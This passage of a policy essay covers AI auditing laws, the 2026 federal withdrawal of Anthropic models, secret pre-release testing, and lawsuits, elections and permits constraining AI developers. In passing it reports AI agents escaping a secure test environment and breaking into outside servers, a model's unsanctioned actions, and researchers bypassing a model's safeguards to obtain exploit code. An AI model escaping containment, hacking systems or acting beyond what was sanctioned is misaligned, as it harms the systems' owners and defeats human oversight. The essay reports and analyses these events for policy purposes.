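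A frontier audit law could avoid the worst of this. New York has a huge number of employers, but there are few leading AI developers, so a regulator could name each company that must be audited. Problems with definitions could still return if the law covered only models above a compute threshold. The difficulty of getting data carries over most directly, because a frontier developer has more secrets than an employer and better lawyers to protect them. Any audit law should therefore specify what the auditor may see and what happens if the company refuses. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do.

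### Private auditors or public ones

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing and governments to supervise them. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and adapt too slowly to new kinds of model. They also think it unwise to give one institution too much power over AI. Governments would still set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors.

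The comparison with accounting is reassuring because private auditors there can handle a company's secrets without leaking them, but worrying because Enron's private auditors failed. Brundage and colleagues make the same point and also cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

Governments can do some of this work themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute found and published Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions, and according to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers have identified problems that developers fixed before release. Government testers don't depend on developers for contracts, but they need a budget and politicians who will let them publish bad news, and in the United States neither is certain.

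A mix of private and public auditing therefore seems best. Private auditors could do the long, detailed work inside companies, and a public body could choose them, pay them from a levy and repeat a sample of their tests. That would keep the private-sector expertise that Brundage and colleagues want and remove the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### California's two audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires an AI company to hire one.

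SB 813 creates a category of approved auditor, the "independent verification organization." By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and when it can suspend them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider auditors' expertise and their independence from the companies they assess, and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved auditors will report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

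The bill author's California State Senate page calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". The statute expressly allows companies to develop or operate AI in California without engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit. A company might still want an audit because, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, the fact that the audit met a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

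Northgate could pay its IVO directly at "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. This rules out paying more for a favorable report, but Northgate would still choose the auditor and could replace it after a harsh one. The law thus allows the basic arrangement that corrupted Gujarat's audits. Its main protection is an agency that can strike off a bad auditor.

AB 1405 regulates who may audit compliance with state law, so a general review of risk like METR's would probably fall outside it. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee, and anyone can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain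 conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Anyone; the state approves some auditors as IVOs | From 2029, only registered auditors, for audits of compliance with state law |
| Who pays | The audited company may pay, but not according to the result | Auditors pay a registration fee |
| What is compulsory for AI companies | Nothing | No audit, but any covered audit they buy must come from a registered auditor |
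| Deadline for the state | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while the audit is under way, though it also forbids conflicts of interest in general terms. An auditor could finish a report on a company on Friday and apply for a job there on Monday. Because the field is so small, a 12-month ban might have kept some good people out of auditing, but it would have removed an obvious temptation to favor a prospective employer.

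An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to a California State Assembly paper. The final law has no commission and focuses on auditors' qualifications, so California could end up with well-qualified auditors but no state standard for them to audit against.

Staffing these schemes will cost money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The higher figure is about what the federal government spends on its whole AI testing centre.

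The two laws make more sense as preparation for mandatory audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that more rules would probably follow and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws, and the recommendations his administration released in November would make independent testing and verification mandatory, according to the Governor of California. If the legislature agreed in 2027 and the requirement took effect the following January, it would start on the day of the agency's deadline for deciding who qualifies as an IVO, and a year before the registry deadline.

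## What governments and companies have done without new laws

California has given itself until 2028 to decide who counts as an approved AI auditor. By contrast, in June 2026 the federal government got two AI models withdrawn worldwide three days after their release. It had no AI statute to rely on, so it used a letter under export law. Governments can evidently act quickly without new legislation, but the public has seen very little of how these decisions were reached or on what evidence.

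### The June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to qualify as covered.

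The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer released it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and officials would choose these partners together. Because the partners would get the model before the public, the government could have it for well over a month before ordinary customers. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

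The order covers models only for their hacking abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing budgets.

An executive order tells agencies what to do. It can't impose new duties on companies unless a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. This order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing, so a developer could ignore the arrangement, at least on paper. J. Benton Heath argues in Just Security that courts would have quickly stopped a compulsory scheme because the order invokes no statute that could support one.

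### Withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including the American customers the order did not cover.

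The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight older or rival models that Anthropic tested could write the same code. If that is right, the withdrawal protected the public from very little, since attackers could have used the other models. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis.

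Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

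The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before anyone should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known what they disagreed about.

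### Whether answering a question is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

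The letter's legal basis is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a statute that fits better, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But both the rule and the statute depend on the idea that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model.

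Export law sometimes covers events inside the United States. If a company in Seattle gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer, the law can treat this as an export to Canada. But this rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

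The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access to the model resembles a release. *Harvard Law Review* replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the rule on foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes finished programs.

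A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which got its models back in under three weeks. A lawsuit might have taken longer and would have added to its existing court fight with the government over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Its choice was sensible, but it left the legal question unresolved for the next company that faces a similar directive.

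### A request to OpenAI

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned a general release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes both Altman's statement and the Axios report.

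The government seems to have used no legal power. It asked and OpenAI agreed, two weeks after the withdrawal of Fable 5. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have agreed without that example. The company may have thought the request reasonable, or it may have wanted to avoid receiving a similar letter.

This is why critics talk about licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". In his Center for American Progress piece, he reasons that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

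The term "de facto licence" fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI wanted to sell a product and waited for officials to agree. It is harder to apply to later models, because a developer that released one without consulting anyone would break no published rule, and nobody outside the system knows how often officials have asked for a delay. A de facto licence can also be worse for a developer than a formal one, because a licensing law would give the company written criteria and a right of appeal.

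### Thirty records, all withheld

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the records and then sued. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

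In September, the government handed over 132 pages on its AI testing framework. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the administration refused to release any of them, despite a September agreement with the group.

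When the White House withheld its records on the framework for reviewing AI models before release, it provided an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern those approvals.

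The government has better reasons for keeping some records secret than others. A list of partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing it could help a competitor or show an attacker whom to target. Publishing a detailed hacking test could help developers train models to pass it. Neither reason justifies withholding the general criteria for deciding that a model is too dangerous to release. The government's answer about its legal authority is stranger, since the only record it cites is a draft executive order from May 24, which it also withheld.

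In Tech Policy Press, Michelle De Mooy reasonably suggests that officials could keep the test itself classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Officials could also publish how many models they had reviewed and how long each review took, without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

### The American and British testers

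CAISI, the federal testing centre, has more technical expertise than authority. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to CAISI since 2024 and that many other leading developers joined in May 2026. Kornbluh puts CAISI's budget at only about $10 million a year.

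The June order gave the main decisions to other agencies and left the standards agency that houses CAISI with only a consulting role. Anthropic says government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that CAISI's researchers later agreed both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI and the bureau that handles export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, but outsiders don't know whether anyone asked CAISI's opinion before sending the letter.

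Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done "no preparatory work" and hired too few experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. More staff at CAISI would help only if the officials who can restrict a model have to listen to them.

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on agreements with developers, but it has had more money and publishes more. In 2023, the government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. Public reports, such as the one it quickly published on Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions, make it more accountable than the American framework, though it cannot order a company to fix anything.

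Voluntary testing has still improved safeguards. Anthropic says that before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two governments' testers tried several versions of its filters and found weaknesses, which it then addressed. A company has good reason to cooperate with testers who find its mistakes privately, but the arrangement is much weaker when fixing the problem would mean giving up a profitable release.

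British testers also depend on American permission. The June 12 letter covered all foreign nationals, presumably including the British institute's staff, who had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Conner asks whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute, one of the most open public testers, could lose early access to the models it most needs to examine.

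### A company slows itself down

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

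These steps affect training and internal use, where the government's June actions had very little effect. But the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay.

Any such estimate depends heavily on what everyone does during the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the January run can use better methods than a November one could have. The company can also run experiments on chips it isn't using for the big run, and its rivals are still training models.

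Some invented numbers illustrate how quickly these effects add up. Suppose Anthropic reaches a dangerous capability only ten days later than it otherwise would have, because research continues. If there is a one in four chance that Anthropic would have got there first, the world gains at most 2.5 days on average. If all the leading developers delayed together, the world would gain up to ten days. The expected delay would be longer if large training runs matter more than research, and shorter if Anthropic is well behind its rivals.

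The estimate is a fair measure of how little one company can slow the field, but it leaves out other benefits the delay might have. Six weeks of security work could make the model harder to steal, which would be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The delay might also make it easier for a competitor to do the same. Outsiders can't yet judge either benefit, and Anthropic can end the delay at any time.

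Some executives want the industry to organise its own oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police one another, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of a government agency. An AI version would have neither the laws nor the agency unless Congress created them. Without them, it could coordinate voluntary delays like Anthropic's but would have trouble compelling a member that refused.

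### Speed and accountability

| Action in 2026 | Legal basis | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Order on early access, June 2 | The president's general authority over agencies | The full text |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1 | Export-control letter | Anthropic's account, and the letter after Bloomberg published it on June 16 |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None apparent; a request | OpenAI's account |
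| Testing framework, finished by August 1 | Undisclosed | Its title, date and length |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced November 30 | None; the company's choice | Amodei's essay |

There is a good case for letting officials act first in an emergency. Suppose someone finds a way to make Heron, a model made by the imaginary Northgate, shut down hospital networks. Hearings would give attackers more time, and publishing the evidence would teach more people the method. Legislators also can't list every danger in advance. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models.

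That case supports secrecy for days or weeks, but it doesn't explain why the public still can't read the framework four months after officials finished it. Officials could restrict a model immediately, justify the restriction to a judge in private within a few days, and publish their reasons once the flaw is fixed. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it lost Fable 5, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process.

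Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart object in particular to the government relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. They think this builds up "regulatory debt", much as programmers build up "technical debt" when they take a shortcut to finish on time and make everything they add afterwards harder to build. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find that this kind of "presidential regulation" is less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

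They propose an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. It would cover more than frontier models, to make up for Congress's failure to properly regulate the cloud computing, app stores and personal data that AI companies also depend on. This would address problems that a frontier law misses, but it would also give Congress far more to disagree about. A short statute on emergency restrictions could pass sooner and leave the larger questions for later.

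Some old laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, fit AI companies well. Export law is a poor fit because it concerns who receives a technology, while the government seemed worried about what anyone, American or foreign, could do with Fable 5.

A shortcut can be worth taking when the deadline is real, just as engineers sometimes accept technical debt to meet one. The risk is that the government will come to depend on the shortcut. If a court decides that using a model isn't an export, officials could lose their quickest way to restrict one, possibly during a much worse emergency than the one in June.

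## What voters, courts and local communities can force

In 2026, people outside both the AI industry and the federal government tried to constrain developers through lawsuits, elections and refused building permits. Developers can't opt out of these measures as they can opt out of voluntary tests.

### Paying for past harm

A court can order a company to pay for past harm or to change its future conduct. Plaintiffs in most private suits against AI developers mainly want money. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, counted seven new product liability suits against OpenAI that month. By October 2026 there were dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

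Causation is the main obstacle. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) alleges that the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT's help. To win, the plaintiff will probably have to persuade a court that the gunman would not have found the same information elsewhere, or gone ahead without it. OpenAI disputes this kind of account. It responded to a Florida lawsuit that describes two shootings by saying that its models repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek real-world support, according to Wise Sports Radio's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

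Florida's attorney general filed that lawsuit, the first by a state against OpenAI, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman as well as the company and alleges deceptive marketing, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, which Florida law defines as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health. Under the deception claims, the state can seek penalties for misleading parents about safety without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

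Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If 100,000 misled users counted as 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion, only about 0.12% of the complaint's $850 billion valuation of OpenAI. Larger payments are possible, as Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

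Compensation works much less well when a catastrophe costs more than the company is worth, and insurance may not pay the rest. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Florida and the eight states

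Florida's original complaint asked for orders against deceptive practices and against collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, but not for a halt to AI development. On September 28, the state asked for a much broader temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state's new grounds included the agents that had broken into outside servers and government websites, as Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*.

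The motion was still pending in mid-November. The two sides had already spent much of the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that a federal judge had found no jurisdiction over the claims. By then, more than three months had passed since Florida sued, nearly long enough for METR's time horizons to double.

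OpenAI paused training its most capable models before Florida filed its motion, so the pause can't be credited to the motion. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) links to a report from September 26, two days before the motion, that OpenAI was pausing training because its agents had escaped a secure test environment again. After the filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training and would not resume without more safeguards, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Florida's June lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the escape is enough to explain the pause.

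On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, although Republicans are usually seen as resisting regulation. The states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants industry-wide policies.

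The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Judges normally fit an order to the wrong that the plaintiff has proved. Proving that OpenAI misled parents would show a need for honest marketing, which has little to do with how the company builds its next model. Nobody knows how to ensure such alignment, either, so the order could amount to a ban.

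Attorneys general can get information much sooner than they can get a judgment. On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face attackers, 15 states demanded an explanation and told the company to stop the tests behind the attack until it showed that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Their letter had no legal force by itself, but on August 21 Alabama issued a binding subpoena for documents that might show a breach of its consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Alabama could demand these records under an ordinary consumer law, even though California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

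### The suit to stop frontier development

In the most ambitious case, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

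The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, because breaking a safety statute while doing business can also be unfair competition. Private plaintiffs can win a court order or get back money the company took from them, but they can't win damages.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

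- recursive self-improvement
- building artificial general intelligence, or anything smarter
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their makers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Their hacking claim looks strongest, because there are victims and unauthorised access is illegal, though proving that a company intended the access would be hard. They cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and the breach of an Australian health database, among other cases. The claim about general intelligence looks weakest, since no American statute clearly forbids building it.

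Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". These quotations make it hard for the companies to call the danger absurd, but a chief executive's forecast doesn't establish that a particular model is unsafe.

#### Standing

Before a court considers any of this, the nonprofits must have standing, meaning a sufficient stake of their own in the dispute. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have needed to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI.

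That argument has a reasonable chance in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that a doctors' association had standing because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, though time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count. The argument would be much weaker in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug could not get standing by spending money to fight its approval. State attorneys general mostly avoid the problem because statutes authorise them to sue for the public.

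#### Judges and technical policy

Even if a California court accepts that the nonprofits have standing, it may decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would make it settle complex policy or do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court used this reasoning in a case about whether nursing homes provided the minimum hours of care, a far simpler question than which AI models are safe to train.

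The nonprofits can make a good argument that no regulator is doing this job, so the court has nothing to interfere with. But a judge may prefer to wait for legislators in Sacramento and Washington, who are debating bills on this subject.

A judge would also have to write an order clear enough for engineers to follow. An order to "stop developing advanced AI" would not make clear whether Anthropic may fix a security flaw in an existing model, or train a small one for hospitals. A narrower order might forbid companies to test hacking agents on any network with a route to the internet. Inspectors could check compliance, and the order would address a kind of incident that has already happened. But it would not affect most frontier development, which is why the nonprofits want a broader order.

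Courts have sometimes supervised complicated institutions anyway. In 2006, a federal judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons, and the court was still overseeing it more than a decade later. Public nuisance law can also lead to large settlements, though slowly. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, other local governments joined, and the remaining companies settled for $305 million in 2019. An AI case that took 19 years would end long after the models involved had gone out of use.

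As of November 13, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response.

#### A lawsuit against slowing down

Courts can also make restraint harder. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 12 and the heads of the other three publicly agreed that day.

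The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. Such agreements are suspect under antitrust law because competitors who agree to produce less can harm their customers. Public agreement with an essay is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal. But the risk of such a lawsuit is a practical obstacle to the shared limits that some AI leaders want. Amodei acknowledged this in his essay and asked the government to mediate or "at least enable" talks between companies. A court order or statute would avoid the problem because the companies would not be agreeing among themselves.

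### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, already have influence over the company without winning a lawsuit. They oversee charitable assets, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Public Citizen urged California early on to investigate whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose (Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*).

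In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage over the plan. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026, so a long court fight could have cost the company $20 billion.

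The officials let the restructuring go ahead that October on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

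On paper, this is one of the strongest controls on any frontier developer, because a committee with access to internal evidence can stop a release without proving anything to a judge. But its members belong to OpenAI's own nonprofit, and the power to halt a release doesn't clearly cover the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack. For a test like that, the committee would have to rely on its broader power to require precautions.

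Little public evidence suggests that anyone has used the conditions to stop a model. This is weak evidence that the conditions don't work, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a delay required by the committee from any other delay. Both attorneys general could resolve this uncertainty by publishing a yearly count of the precautions the committee has required. They have less leverage than in 2025, when OpenAI needed their cooperation to get its funding, but they can still go to court if the company breaks its commitments.

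### AI money and the 2026 midterms

Voters can replace the people who write the laws, but AI companies and their investors can pay to influence which candidates voters hear about. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A voter who wants to punish the AI industry could therefore end up supporting a candidate whom part of that industry paid to promote.

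Neither side won a clear victory in the early primaries. In March 2026, a committee linked to Public First Action spent over $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who beat a challenger by about one percentage point. The race was close enough that the money may have decided it, but so could many other factors. In Illinois that month, an affiliate of Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her Democratic primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his.

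These contests are also weak evidence of voters' opinions on AI, because the advertisements are often about other subjects. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Opponents of AI regulation had paid for that advertisement, but someone who voted against Bores because of it was not voting against AI regulation.

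In November, Democrats won back control of Congress. Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI, so their win could lead to a federal law. AI may not be why they won, since the president's party has lost House seats at every midterm since 1938 except in 1998 and 2002, usually for reasons such as prices and the president's popularity.

Even voters who care a great deal about AI may not change an election's result. If 5% of voters in a district call AI their most important issue and favour the Democrat by 60% to 40%, they add one percentage point to the Democrat's margin. If half of that advantage comes from people who would have voted Democratic anyway, AI's effect is half a point, enough to change only the closest races. Researchers could estimate this effect better by asking the same people how they planned to vote before and after they heard about a candidate's AI policy.

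The industry's clearest electoral warning came a year earlier, over electricity. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates power prices with Democrats, each of whom won roughly 60% of the vote. The campaign focused on rising bills, and the state's largest utility was planning a huge expansion, mostly to supply data centres. Democrats also did well in other states that night, but a margin that wide suggests that bills moved some votes.

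### Data centres and building permits

Local governments have power over a frontier developer long before it trains a model, because the data centres it needs require approval for land, water or power lines. They have grown more confident in using that power. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. That December, the council in Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected an AI data centre.

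In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure that requires a public vote before the city grants big tax incentives to future projects. The measure didn't stop the large campus that developers were already building there for OpenAI and Oracle.

States can restrict construction over a larger area than towns can. Maine's legislature voted in 2026 to pause large data centres until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York's halt the same year is a bigger obstacle for the industry than any town's, but it applies only within the state. A company that can't build near Buffalo can look in Ohio or Texas, and customers in New York can keep using models that run there.

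Tucson's experience shows how easily a project can get around a local refusal. In August 2025, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the land for a data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water in a desert. The developer went ahead on the same land, which remained outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. Residents had won a change that mattered to people worried about their wells, but they had no influence over which AI models anyone would train there.

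A council would also have trouble using its powers to regulate AI itself. It can ask about noise, water and traffic because those are effects of using the land. If it refused a permit because the owner had not tested its models for deception, a court would probably find that the council had exceeded its authority.

Refusals could still slow AI development if there were enough of them. Suppose that they left a developer with 20% less computing power than it had planned. It would need algorithms 1.25 times as efficient to make up the difference. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that takes

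$$\frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 6} \approx 0.125 \text{ years}$$

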